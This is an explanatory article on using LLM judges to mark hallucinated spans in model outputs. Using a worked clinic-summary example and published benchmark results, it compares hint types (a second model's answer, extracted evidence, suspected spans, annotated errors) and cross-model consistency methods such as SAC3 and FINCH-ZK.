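# Giving an LLM judge another model's answer as a hint when it checks an output for hallucinations

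## What a judge model does, and what a second model's hint adds

Large language models often write fluent sentences that are false or go beyond the material they were given. Researchers call such content hallucination. People can't check machine-written text as fast as it is now produced, so developers commonly have another language model, the judge, check it. The judge receives the text to be checked (the checked output) and the source, meaning the document, image or other evidence the output should agree with. It then reports what in the output lacks support. Judges make many mistakes, and one inexpensive remedy is to add a hint to the judge's prompt. The hint is material from a second model, such as its own answer to the same question. A good hint can point the judge to an error it would otherwise miss, but a wrong or incomplete one can make it flag correct text.

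In a made-up example, a source reads "The clinic opened in 2011 and treated 340 patients in its first year, most of them children." A model summarises it as "The clinic treated 430 patients in its first year, most of them children, with city funding." The summary transposes the digits of the patient count and adds city funding, which the source doesn't mention. The remark about children is correct.

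### Unsupported by the source, or false about the world

The number in the clinic summary contradicts the source. The claim about city funding does not, and it may be true. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, distinguishes faithfulness from factuality. Faithfulness is whether the source supports a statement, and factuality is whether the statement is true of the world at a given date. A statement can have either property without the other. If the city did pay for the clinic, "with city funding" is factual but unfaithful. If the source had the opening year wrong, a summary that repeated 2011 would be faithful but false.

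The judge therefore needs only the source to test faithfulness, and anything else it learned in training is a distraction. To test factuality, it needs evidence from outside the source, such as search results or a reference work, or its own memory if neither is available.

Judges confuse whether a claim is true with whether the document supports it. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called FINAL from 1,405 pairs of documents and summaries, and asked four large models from 2024 to list everything in each summary that the document did not support. The errors the models missed most often were true statements that had been added to the summary. Annotators then replaced these with false ones of the same kind, for example by changing London to another British city. GPT-4o, the only model given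 this second test, caught 88.1% of the false versions. Neither version was in the document, so the model was probably checking the summary partly against its own memory.

Memory helps less when the source is a record of one particular event. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on two kinds of planted error. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged about 84% of factual passages and question-answer texts correctly. On logs of AI agents using tools, where the judge has to follow what happened in that log, the best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. The gap is only suggestive, because the two tasks differ in more than the kind of evidence they require.

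### Whole answer, claim, span

A judge can give its verdict at three levels of detail. One is a single label for the whole answer, such as "the clinic summary contains unsupported content." This is enough to filter out bad answers, but an editor who wants to repair one can't use it to find the unsupported content.

For a verdict on claims, someone (usually another model) first splits the output into statements that the judge can check separately, such as "the clinic treated 430 patients in its first year", "most of them were children" and "the city funded it". The judge rejects the first and third and accepts the second. If "treated 430 patients, most of them children" were a single claim, the judge would have to reject all of it because the number is wrong, even though the detail about children is correct. For this reason, Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing claim scores when the outputs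 were split in different ways.

In localization, the judge marks the exact spans of words at fault, here "430" and "city funding". Span verdicts convert easily into coarser ones, since any mark means that the answer contains an error. Converting them can also work better than asking for the coarser verdict directly. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models missed more faulty summaries when asked for a plain yes or no on each one than when they had to list every error and the researchers derived the yes or no from the list. The plain question produced fewer false alarms, but the list performed better overall.

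### Scoring the marks

Call the set of characters that human annotators marked G, for gold, and the set that the judge marked M. The usual measures all come from the overlap of the two:

- precision = |M ∩ G| / |M|, the share of the judge's marks that are right
- recall = |M ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the gold marks that the judge found
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- intersection-over-union (IoU) = |M ∩ G| / |M ∪ G|

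In the clinic summary, the gold marks cover "430" (3 characters) and "city funding" (12, with the space), 15 in all. Suppose the judge marks "430 patients" and "city funding", 24 characters in all. Recall is 1 because the judge marked all 15 gold characters. Precision is 15/24, or 0.625, F1 is 0.77, and IoU is 0.625. The judge found both errors, but marking the extra word "patients" and the space before it lowered its IoU from 1 to 0.625.

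F1 is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. For a single item, IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1), so they rise and fall together. Huang and Lane (2026) note this in *SHAM-Bench* in defence of using F1 alone. Many benchmarks apply the same formulas to tokens, the word pieces that models process, instead of characters.

A further measure, Spearman's rank correlation, makes use of disagreement between annotators. Suppose that all three annotators of the clinic summary mark "430" and two mark "city funding". Each character's gold probability is the share of annotators who marked it, so it is 1 for "430", 0.67 for "city funding" and 0 for the rest of the sentence. The judge also gives each character a probability, and the correlation compares the two orderings. A judge that assigns 0.9 to "430", 0.6 to "city funding" and 0 elsewhere gets a perfect 1, because only the order counts.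 If it reverses its confidence in the two errors, the correlation over the 92 characters falls only to 0.99. If it misses "430" entirely, the correlation falls to 0.84.

IoU requires a yes-or-no label for every character, and benchmarks derive that label from the annotations differently. In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition on marking hallucinations in answers in 14 languages, a character counted as hallucinated for IoU if more than half of the annotators had marked it, according to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a report by one of the competing teams. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the competition's successor, for text about images, counts a character if any annotator marked it. If only one of three annotators includes the word "patients" when marking the error in the clinic summary, the judge's "430 patients" is exactly right under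 the 2026 rule but too wide under the 2025 rule.

If neither the annotators nor the judge mark an error, IoU is zero divided by zero. *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), by another Mu-SHROOM team, sets it to 1.0, treating the case as perfect agreement. A judge that marks nothing therefore gets full credit on items without errors. The SHROOM-Visions organisers ran a baseline that never marks anything. It scored 0.155 in English, where 15.48% of the test items had no gold mark, and 0.256 in Chinese, where 25.53% had none. The best English system scored 0.486. The baseline's scores show that full credit requires both sides to be empty, since it would otherwise have scored 1, although the overview's wording could suggest that one empty side is enough.

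Under this rule, an item that contains errors loses only a fraction of its score for one stray mark, while a clean item drops from 1 to 0. A hint that makes the judge slightly more likely to mark errors can therefore help it find more real ones and still lower the average score, if the test set has enough clean items.

### How well judges localize errors without a hint

SHAM-Bench is the broadest recent test. Huang and Lane built it by merging six human-annotated datasets, for a total of 6,461 examples across six tasks: open questions, questions about a given passage, text written from structured data, biographies, summaries and translations. They gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the question, the evidence and the response, and prompted it to list the unsupported passages. Its token F1, averaged over the six tasks, was 0.498 with reasoning and 0.425 without. The best specially trained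 detector, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on a dataset called RAGTruth, scored only slightly higher, at 0.518, even though about 41% of the benchmark comes from RAGTruth.

Much of the shortfall comes from differences in where spans start and end. When Huang and Lane scored the same GPT-5-mini method by sentence, its F1 was 0.691. Its marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 gold spans (74.9%), but often started or ended in very different places. Marks that ran too long did so by an average of 23 words. Faulty labels probably explain another part of the shortfall. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 2,524 spans that the judge missed entirely and classified 64% as annotators' errors, though no expert checked that classification.

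People also disagree about where a hallucination starts and ends. Belikova and Rykov took 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM and scored each annotator against the majority of the others. The average annotator got a character F1 of 0.653 and an IoU of 0.561. As a judge, GPT-5-mini got a token F1 of 0.642 on the Mu-SHROOM part of SHAM-Bench. One F1 counts characters and the other tokens, and the gold annotations may differ too, but on these short answers (46 words on average) the judge seems to have agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. An F1 of 1 is not a realistic target there. On FAVABench, a set of open questions whose answers average 278 words, the same judge scored only 0.260.

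Disagreement over where an error starts and ends can't explain all the errors that judges miss, because they also miss errors on FINAL, which doesn't score those boundaries. FINAL describes each error briefly in plain language, and a model gets credit if its own description matches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step, had the best result, with an F1 of 0.67, and it missed a third of the errors.

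Judges score lowest on long descriptions of images. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 images with captions by Gemini 3 Pro that average more than 200 words, and had annotators correct them. The judge had to reproduce each caption with tags around the wrong words. Of the models available in early 2026, the best reached a token F1 of 0.13. The researchers also planted errors in the corrected captions, discarding any that a model could spot from the text alone. The best F1 on these was 0.66. Researchers often test judges on planted errors because they need no separate labelling. The models ranked much the same on both kinds of error, so planted errors can show which judge is better, but they greatly overstate how well every judge finds the errors that models make by themselves. Any gain from a hint that was measured only on planted errors may also be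 overstated.

### Adding the hint

The blind verdict, J(source, output), is the judge's verdict when it sees only the source and the output. When the prompt also includes a hint, the judge gives the hinted verdict, J(source, output, hint). If the judge, the instructions and the output stay the same, any difference between the two verdicts comes from the hint or from randomness in how the judge generates text.

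In the simplest case, the hint model answers the original question from the same source but is not given the output under review, so its answer is not a verdict on that output. The judge has to find where the hint and the output differ and work out what each difference means.

A hint is another model's answer and may be wrong, whereas a gold reference is an answer the experimenter has already established as correct. The judge can therefore mark an output wrong if it contradicts a gold reference, but if it contradicts a hint, the judge has to check the source to find out which of them is wrong. A hint also differs from a vote, in which several models judge the output separately and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. The weight given to a hint depends instead on how the judge responds to its prompt.

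When there is no source and the judge must assess a claim about the world from memory, the hint is the only outside evidence in the prompt. The judge can check it only against what it learned in training. Even when there is a source, a hint can make it harder to keep the two senses of hallucination separate. If the hint model drew on its training as well as the source and mentioned the city's money, its answer would make "with city funding" look better supported, even though the source doesn't mention funding.

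A little extra information can change a judge's verdicts. In one comparison, Peisakhovsky and colleagues used only summaries that contained errors and told the models this. GPT-4o's recall rose from 0.51 to 0.55 and its precision fell from 0.77 to 0.70, which left F1 at 0.62. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores did not change. The added information was true in every case, but it didn't indicate where to look for the errors, whereas a second model's answer can.

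In the clinic example, suppose the blind judge marked "city funding" but missed the transposed digits. The hint, "The clinic opened in 2011 and treated 340 patients," exposes the error because the prompt now contains 340 as well as the output's 430, and the source confirms 340.

The hint, however, does not mention children or funding. A short answer omits many true details, so leaving these two out is not evidence against either. Only the source distinguishes them, because it supports the detail about children and does not mention funding. A judge that copies, meaning that it takes the hint's content as its verdict without checking the source, flags both details and is right about the funding only by luck.

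| Judge | Words marked | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | F1 if each phrase counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | "city funding" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Hinted, checks the source | "430"; "city funding" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hinted, copies | "430"; "most of them children"; "city funding" | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The copying judge scores much worse than the blind one when every character counts equally, because the extra number it correctly flagged is 3 characters long and the phrase it wrongly flagged is 21. If each phrase counts once regardless of length, the copying judge scores better. All three judges return the correct verdict that the summary contains an error, so an experiment that recorded only that verdict would find that the hint made no difference.

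## Choosing what the hint contains

A hint can be another model's full answer, evidence extracted from the source, a list of suspected spans, or known errors in other models' outputs on the same source. In the clinic example, each type helps the judge with a different part of the summary and makes a different mistake more likely. The example prompts below are made up, and each would follow the source, the summary and the instruction "List the exact words in the summary that the source does not support."

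### Localization with and without a second model's text

No published experiment seems to have scored a judge's spans with and without a second model's answer while keeping everything else the same. The closest comes from the Mu-SHROOM competition, which supplied questions and answers but no source documents. Tufa, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *FiRC-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge in 14 languages and tried three prompts:

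- **No reference.** The judge saw only the question and the answer to be checked.
- **Own answer.** The judge first answered the question itself. A second prompt then asked it to find hallucinations by comparing the two answers.
- **Search answer.** Perplexity, a service that combines a language model with web search, wrote the reference text instead.

| Language | IoU, no reference | IoU, own answer | IoU, search answer | Correlation, no reference | Correlation, own answer | Correlation, search answer |
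|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.386 | 0.491 | 0.489 | 0.345 | 0.423 | 0.421 |
| Basque | 0.471 | 0.534 | 0.557 | 0.440 | 0.497 | 0.543 |
| Catalan | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.637 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.686 |
| Chinese | 0.278 | 0.421 | 0.414 | 0.194 | 0.292 | 0.283 |
| Czech | 0.300 | 0.388 | 0.456 | 0.318 | 0.429 | 0.501 |
| English | 0.388 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.524 |
| Farsi | 0.589 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.569 | 0.663 | 0.655 |
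| Finnish | 0.452 | 0.604 | 0.617 | 0.442 | 0.539 | 0.543 |
| French | 0.409 | 0.551 | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
| German | 0.397 | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.513 | 0.541 |
| Hindi | 0.658 | 0.676 | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.715 | 0.748 |
| Italian | 0.651 | 0.703 | 0.741 | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.758 |
| Spanish | 0.342 | 0.396 | 0.431 | 0.418 | 0.535 | 0.543 |
| Swedish | 0.515 | 0.615 | 0.624 | 0.432 | 0.384 | 0.442 |
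| Unweighted mean | 0.452 | 0.542 | 0.568 | 0.453 | 0.529 | 0.556 |

Using the search answer as the hint raised mean IoU by 0.116, while using the judge's own answer raised it by 0.090, so more than three quarters of the gain needed no second model. GPT-4o-mini could apparently produce many of the right answers but didn't use them in its checks until it had written them down. The search answer gave a higher IoU than the judge's own answer in 12 languages, by 0.068 in Czech but by only 0.001 in English.

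Perplexity also searched the web, so even the remaining 0.026 isn't purely the effect of a second model. Adding a reference also meant changing the instructions, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference either. Tufa and colleagues did not filter Perplexity's text or report how often it was right, so the averages combine errors that the reference fixed with errors it caused.

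Vázquez and colleagues briefly describe each team's system in the 2026 competition on text about images, and none of the descriptions mentions a judge that sees another model's answer. The other evidence on what to put in a hint comes from different tasks, or from systems that changed several things at once.

### Another model's full answer

> Another model summarised the same source as: "The clinic opened in 2011 and treated 340 patients." This may contain mistakes and leaves things out. Where it disagrees with the summary you are checking, use the source to decide which is right.

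As before, this hint exposes "430" but not "city funding". A judge that copies the hint will also mark true details missing from it, such as "most of them children", as hallucinations.

MeSSI, another Mu-SHROOM entry, had this weakness built in. López-Ponce, Salas-Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *GIL-IIMAS UNAM at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, retrieved two Wikipedia pages for each question and had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, write a reference answer from their summaries. Instead of an LLM judge, they used a program that marked nouns, names, numbers and adjectives in the checked answer as hallucinated if they did not match the reference. For a question about the film in which James Bond drives an Aston Martin V12 Vanquish, the reference named *Die Another Day* and the program marked the answer "Skyfall".

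The method suits one-word answers, but the checked answers averaged 39 words in English and the references only 16. Much of a typical answer therefore had nothing in the reference to match, whether it was true or not. In 50 of the 154 English cases, the reference was useless because Llama replied that the retrieved text did not contain the information. MeSSI's IoU was 0.461 in English and 0.281 in Spanish, but these scores can't show what a judge would have done with the same references. The 50 useless replies do show how often a cheap hint model may return nothing that a judge could use, so developers should filter out such replies before they reach the judge.

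*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compares several kinds of hint more carefully, though on a different task. Its judges check whether an AI agent filled in a software command correctly, for example with the right ID for a rental car. They score one value at a time and don't mark spans. Results are given as AUROC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. The table shows results for two of the judges, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. In FC-RewardBench, each task is a single request, and the judge is given all of it. In ComplexFuncBench, the tasks have many steps, and the judge is given a shortened log.

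| Added to the judge's prompt | FC-RewardBench, 8B judge | FC-RewardBench, 27B judge | ComplexFuncBench, 8B judge | ComplexFuncBench, 27B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.8 | 92.0 | 66.8 | 78.9 |
| The value the judge itself expects | 81.8 | 92.5 | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| Passages quoted as evidence for the proposed value | 77.7 | 91.9 | 64.8 | 88.1 |
| A revised version of the proposed command | 87.1 | 93.7 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
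| The value another model run expects, and where it comes from | 89.5 | 93.4 | 83.1 | 95.1 |

The 27B model wrote the hints in the last three rows. For the last row, it was given the full log but not the proposed value, so that hint is the closest to an independent answer. That hint raised AUROC for every judge on every benchmark. The large gains on ComplexFuncBench come partly from information that the judge didn't have, so gains should be smaller for a judge that has the whole source. FC-RewardBench is a better comparison for the clinic example. On that benchmark, the 8B judge gained 10.7 points from the larger model's answer and only 3.0 from its own, the opposite of the pattern in Tufa and colleagues' experiment. The 27B judge gained 1.4 points from a hint written by the same model.

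Ma and colleagues also tested whether the hint model should see the output the judge is checking. When it did, it gave the output's wrong value as the correct one up to six times as often. The judges then scored better on ComplexFuncBench but worse on the other two benchmarks. It is still safer to give the hint model only the source and the original task. A hint model that has read "430 patients" in the output may well repeat the number, and the judge would then mistake the repetition for independent support.

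An independent answer can also differ from the checked output when both are right. Ma and colleagues warn that a hint naming one acceptable value may lead the judge to reject another. Summaries can differ even more, because two good summaries of the same source often select different facts and round numbers differently. If the clinic summary had read "more than 300 patients", a hint of "340 patients" would not be a reason to mark it.

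### Evidence extracted from the source

> Another model picked out this passage as relevant to the summary: "treated 340 patients in its first year". Use it to find the right place in the source, then check the whole summary against the full source.

This hint is hardly needed when the source is one sentence long, but in a fifty-page report it could save the judge a long search. It exposes "430" as the full answer does, with the practical advantage that a program can check whether the quoted words occur in the source and keep invented quotations from reaching the judge.

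A real quotation can still mislead the judge. This one stops just before "most of them children", so a judge that treats it as the whole source will mark that detail as unsupported. A judge can also accept a wrong detail if the hint model looks for passages that match the checked output. If the source also reported that the clinic treated 430 patients in its second year, a quotation containing "430 patients" would be genuine but would make the output's wrong number look right.

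Ma and colleagues tested this second mistake by taking 59 wrong values that happened to appear somewhere in the agent's log and showing the judges the surrounding passages. All four judges gave the wrong values higher scores after seeing the passages, by 14 to 39 points on average. Three of them accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 values, while the 27B judge accepted only 2. This may explain why quoted passages helped all four judges less than a written-out answer did on all three benchmarks, and why they slightly lowered the 8B judge's scores in the table above.

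Relevant evidence may also not help much if the judge still has to work out what follows from it. Some correct values in FC-RewardBench were defaults, which apply when the user doesn't specify a value. Judges often rejected these values, even though the prompt already listed the defaults. In 142 such cases, a hint that repeated the default and listed related words from the request changed the acceptance rate by at most 6 points. When the hint explained that the default applied and why, the judges accepted between 73% and 88% of the values. For the clinic, "The source gives 340 patients, so 430 is wrong" would probably work better than the quotation alone, but the judge would then rely on the hint model's reasoning as well as on the source.

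When the source is an image, the extracted evidence can be the text in it. Schwartz (2026), in *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*, ran text-recognition software on the competition's images and gave the result to a judge with about 400 billion parameters. The text went between the original question and the answer to be checked, under the label "EXTRACTED IMAGE TEXT". Schwartz also instructed the judge to treat the text as a possibly noisy signal, not as ground truth. On validation data, the mean correlation between the judge's probabilities and the annotators' rose from 0.264 to 0.303, with gains in all four languages.

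That gain may not mean the judge found more errors. Like IoU, the correlation score gives credit for empty predictions on clean items, so a judge that never marks anything would have scored 0.287 on this data, between the two results. Schwartz warns that the judge with image text scored no better than this. The paper later reports exactly 0.287 for that judge, without explaining the difference from 0.303. The extra text may have helped the judge read the images, or it may have made it leave more answers unmarked.

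Results from a much smaller model, which Schwartz trained on the competition's data, are somewhat better evidence that the text was useful. Its correlation in English rose from 0.331 to 0.342 with the text, and the gain was larger on the 149 of 401 items where the software found any text, at 0.021. But text recognition can also introduce errors. If the clinic's source were a photographed notice and the software misread 340 as 430, the hint would support the mistake in the summary.

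### A list of suspected spans

> Another model flagged "430" and "most of them children" as possible hallucinations. Either may be correct, and the model may have missed other errors. Check each against the source, then check the rest of the summary.

This hint gives the judge the exact span of one error, "430". A careful judge would confirm that error, dismiss the false alarm about children, and go on to find "city funding", which the hint omits, but a careless one could accept the false alarm or stop at the end of the list.

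One successful Mu-SHROOM system had no step for finding errors missing from the list. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used four large models from 2024 and early 2025. One of them proposed hallucinated spans, and the other three separately gave each span a probability of being hallucinated. The system kept a span if its average probability was at least 0.7. In tuning, a threshold of 0.5 let through too many false alarms and 0.8 removed too many real errors. The models then changed roles until each had proposed spans once.

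With the best proposer for each language, the system came first in Arabic (IoU 0.669) and Basque (0.612) and sixth of 44 in English (0.531). Because the three checking models rated only the proposed spans, they could remove false alarms but couldn't add errors the proposer had missed. In Italian, IoU was 0.736 when GPT-4o proposed the spans and 0.484 when Qwen-2.5-Max did. The checkers changed too, but two of the three were the same in both cases, so much of the difference probably came from the proposer. The choice of proposer hardly mattered in English, where scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.531. Hikal and colleagues did not report how the proposers scored without the checkers, so the value of the checking step is unknown.

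A suspected-span hint can also be a single word. *Ask a Local* (2025) uses a score based on disagreement between specialised models to pick out suspicious words in an answer. An instruction-following model then receives each word and proposes the full span around it, usually a name or a clause. This could help with span boundaries, where judges lose much of their score. But the request presupposes that the word belongs to a hallucination, so the second model has no obvious way to reject a false alarm. If the score wrongly flagged "children", the second model might extend the span from those 8 characters to the 21 of "most of them children".

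The wording of the request therefore matters more with this hint than with the others. A judge told to "Decide whether this is an error, and if so mark it" can disagree with the hint, while one told to "Find the boundaries of this error" is asked only where the error starts and ends.

### Known errors in other outputs on the same source

> Another model summarised the same source as "The clinic opened in 2012 with a city grant." A reviewer marked "2012" as an error because the source gives 2011, and "with a city grant" because the source does not mention funding. The summary you are checking may contain similar errors, different ones or none.

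This is the only one of the four example hints that exposes "city funding". An ordinary answer rarely lists what the source leaves out, but a reviewer who marks an unsupported addition has to note that the source doesn't mention it. The hint doesn't help with "430", and it may lead the judge to look only for the errors in the example or to expect errors in a summary that has none.

FaithJudge, a method for comparing how often different models hallucinate, gives its judge this kind of hint. As Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe it, the prompt contains other models' summaries of the same article, together with human annotations. For each hallucination, the annotations include:

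- the words that the annotators marked in the summary
- a reference to the source
- a label: "Unwanted" for contradicted or unsupported content, "Benign" for content that is absent from the article but true according to world knowledge, or "Questionable" for unclear cases.

This hint is more reliable than one a model produced alone because people judge the other models' outputs. It is also far more expensive, because someone has to annotate several outputs for every source.

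Tamber and colleagues tested the method on FaithBench, which has 75 articles with ten summaries each, all by different models. To check one summary, the judge's prompt included the other nine with their annotations, and the judge gave a verdict on the whole summary instead of marking spans. The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries the judge caught and the share of sound ones it passed. Compared with the best prompt without examples, the annotated summaries raised this score from 68.8% to 84.0% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, and from 65.9% to 79.5% for GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest judge with the annotations in its prompt, scored about 61% with or without them.

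FaithBench contains articles on which earlier detectors disagreed, which left more room for improvement than usual. On the RAGTruth dataset, o3-mini gained 3.8 points on answers to questions, 4.6 on summaries and 10.0 on texts written from structured data.

As Tamber and colleagues added more examples, the judge caught more faulty summaries but also wrongly flagged slightly more sound ones. With nine examples, it caught 322 of the 396 summaries labelled "Unwanted" and flagged 27 of the 203 sound ones. It passed 50 of the 84 labelled "Benign", a group that would include "with city funding" if the city really had paid for the clinic. Even annotated examples may therefore not stop a judge from passing true additions, and the word "Benign" in the prompt may even have encouraged this judge to pass them. A neutral label such as "not in the source" would be better for anyone who wants such additions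 marked.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the prompt produced the gain. Tamber and colleagues did not test the nine summaries without their annotations, which would have been close to giving the judge nine alternative answers. They also did not test annotated summaries of other articles, which would have shown the judge what counts as an error without giving it any information about the current article.

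Examples from other sources are easier to obtain. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading system in that year's image competition that used them. One of its five judges received six annotated examples with a similar image, question and answer, each containing at least three hallucinated spans. Such examples can teach the judge the output format and the annotators' habits, including how long a marked span should be, but they can't show what is in the new image. If every example contains several errors, the judge may also become biased toward finding errors in every answer.

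### Wording the hint, and what to do about omissions

Small changes in wording can have large effects, especially if the judge can't see the source. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, Kumar (2026) had a model answer questions about an animated film and cite a frame for each claim. A vision model then captioned each cited frame without knowing the claim. A language model with 3 billion parameters compared the claim with the caption, without seeing the frame itself.

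A strict prompt made this judge flag all 40 claims, including one that mentioned a squirrel where the caption had "a squirrel character". A softer prompt that told it to tolerate paraphrase made it flag none. Neither result was useful, because some of the claims were accurate and others were invented. The judge had only two short texts to compare, so it couldn't check the frame to decide whether a difference mattered.

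Kumar then replaced the judge with a small classifier trained to decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The system flagged any claim that the caption did not support, even if the caption did not contradict it. This caught 11 of the 14 claims the model made in answer to questions with a false premise, such as one about the colour of a car in a film without cars. It flagged none of the 19 claims that answered ordinary factual questions. The caption contradicted only 4 of the 11 claims caught and did not mention the other 7, so omission was a more useful sign than contradiction.

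But omission worked here because the model had written its claims from earlier captions of the same film by the same vision model, so a true claim was likely to appear in the new caption as well. Hints rarely have such a connection to the checked output. An independent answer to the same question has none, and it may leave out many true details. The study also covered only one film and 12 questions, and its tables give different figures for how many claims the classifier flagged (68% in one, 12 of 40 in another).

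The more complete the hint is, the more strongly a detail's absence from it suggests a hallucination. Suppose that 10% of the details in a set of summaries are unsupported and that the hint never repeats an unsupported detail. For every 100 details in the summaries, a hint that includes 30% of the supported ones omits 63 supported details and all 10 unsupported ones. The chance that an omitted detail is unsupported is then 10/73, or about 14%, which is only slightly above the original 10%. If the hint includes 90% of the supported details, it omits only 9 of them, and the chance rises to 10/19, or about 53%, so a judge that marked every omitted detail as a hallucination would still be wrong almost half the time.

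When the judge has the source, then, omission from the hint should not count as evidence of an error. At most it is a reason to look the detail up. Omission from the source is different, because that is what makes a detail unsupported. A prompt that keeps the two apart could read:

> The notes below come from another model and may be wrong or incomplete. Use them only to decide where to look. Mark words in the summary if the source contradicts them or does not support them. For each contradiction, quote the words in the source. Do not mark a detail just because the notes leave it out. Check the parts of the summary that the notes do not cover. If the source supports everything, mark nothing.

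In the clinic example, a judge that followed these instructions would mark "430" and quote "340 patients", mark "city funding" because the source doesn't mention it, and leave the mention of children unmarked. Requiring a quotation also lets a program check part of the judge's work. No one has tested this exact wording, and Schwartz did not compare the "signal, not ground truth" instruction with a prompt that lacked it, so it is unclear how much such cautions help.

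When there is no source, as in Mu-SHROOM, the judge can't look up a detail that the hint leaves out. If the hint is thorough, the omission may be weak evidence of hallucination, and the judge could give the detail a somewhat higher probability. It should keep high probabilities for details that the hint contradicts or that the judge has other reasons to doubt.

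## Checking the output claim by claim against other models' answers

With a single hint, the verdict depends on how the judge treats that one answer. A more developed procedure collects answers to the same question from several models. The judge compares each part of the checked output with one answer at a time, and a fixed formula combines its judgements. A mistake in one answer then counts for less, and a detail missing from one answer may appear in another. Researchers call this cross-model consistency checking. Most versions use no source document, so they measure whether other models agree with a statement, not whether a source supports it.

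### The assumption that independent models rarely invent the same detail

The procedure assumes, as *CrossCheckGPT* (2024) states directly, that independent systems are unlikely to hallucinate the same content, whereas true content tends to recur across their answers. For example, three models that have learned where a mathematician took her doctorate will name the same university, but three that haven't will probably each name a different one. The assumption is weaker for similar models because they share some of their errors. In CrossCheckGPT's text experiments, the eight models that supplied answers came from only two families, Llama 2 and Mistral.

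Earlier methods compared an output only with more answers from the model that wrote it. The best known, SelfCheckGPT (2023), flags statements that the new answers don't support. This works if the model guesses differently each time, but not if it repeats the same mistake. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that said 3691 is not prime because it is divisible by 7 and 13. When asked again, the model still said 3691 was not prime, once giving different divisors. Rewording the question or giving it to a second model produced the correct answer, that 3691 is prime.

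SAC3 uses both remedies, rewording the question and asking a second model. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, of each remedy in separating GPT-3.5's true answers from its false ones on two sets of 250 general-knowledge questions.

| Answers used for the comparison | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, same question | 74.2 | 70.5 |
| GPT-3.5, reworded questions | 81.3 | 77.2 |
| Guanaco-33B, original and reworded questions | 88.0 | 72.7 |
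| Both models, combining the two rows above | 87.0 | 77.2 |

Rewording the questions helped on both sets. Replacing GPT-3.5 with Guanaco-33B added another 6.7 points on HotpotQA but lowered the score by 4.5 on NQ-open. Zhang and colleagues note that Guanaco was the better model on HotpotQA, while GPT-3.5 was competitive on NQ-open. Guanaco did worst on invented claims about where US senators had studied. It often refused to answer, and the check caught only 46% of the false claims, compared with 97% when using GPT-3.5 and reworded questions.

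*CrossCheckGPT* was designed to rank models by how much they hallucinate, but it also compares two ways of using other models to check a biography. In the first, the other models wrote their own biographies of the same people, and a judge compared each sentence of the checked biography with theirs. In the second, the other models read the checked biography and reported any factual errors. Scores from the first method had a correlation of 0.82 with scores based on the real Wikipedia articles, compared with only 0.18 for the second. These were small models from 2023 and early 2024, which could apparently write down what they knew more reliably than they could find errors in another model's text.

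### FINCH-ZK step by step

Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, describe FINCH-ZK, a system from Amazon Web Services that both finds suspect sentences and rewrites them. "Zero-knowledge" means that it consults no database or search engine. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. It prepares seven versions of the prompt. One is the original, one asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one asks for at least 1,000 words. A language model writes the other four: a paraphrase, a version with added context, a version with added questions, and a version broken into smaller questions.
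2. Four models answer these prompts: Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The system shuffles the models and the prompts and cycles through both lists until it has ten answers.
3. A program splits the checked output into blocks, one per sentence.
4. A judge, the small model Claude 3 Haiku, compares each block with each answer. It replies "no" if the block directly contradicts the answer, "neutral" if the answer doesn't contain enough related content, and "yes" otherwise. An output of eleven sentences takes 110 such judgements.
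5. A formula turns the judgements on each block into a score between 0 and 1.
6. If the score is too high for the block to count as accurate, the judge summarises the conflicts and another model rewrites the block. That model then revises the whole output with the other models' answers in view.

The score in step 5 is a weighted average over the answers:

score = Σ (weight × value) / Σ weight

A "yes" has the value 0 and weight 2, a "neutral" has the value 0.5 and weight 1, and a "no" has the value 1 and weight 4. FINCH-ZK labels a block accurate if its score is at most 0.33, contradicted if it is at least 0.67, and neutral in between. It labels the whole output non-factual if any block is contradicted.

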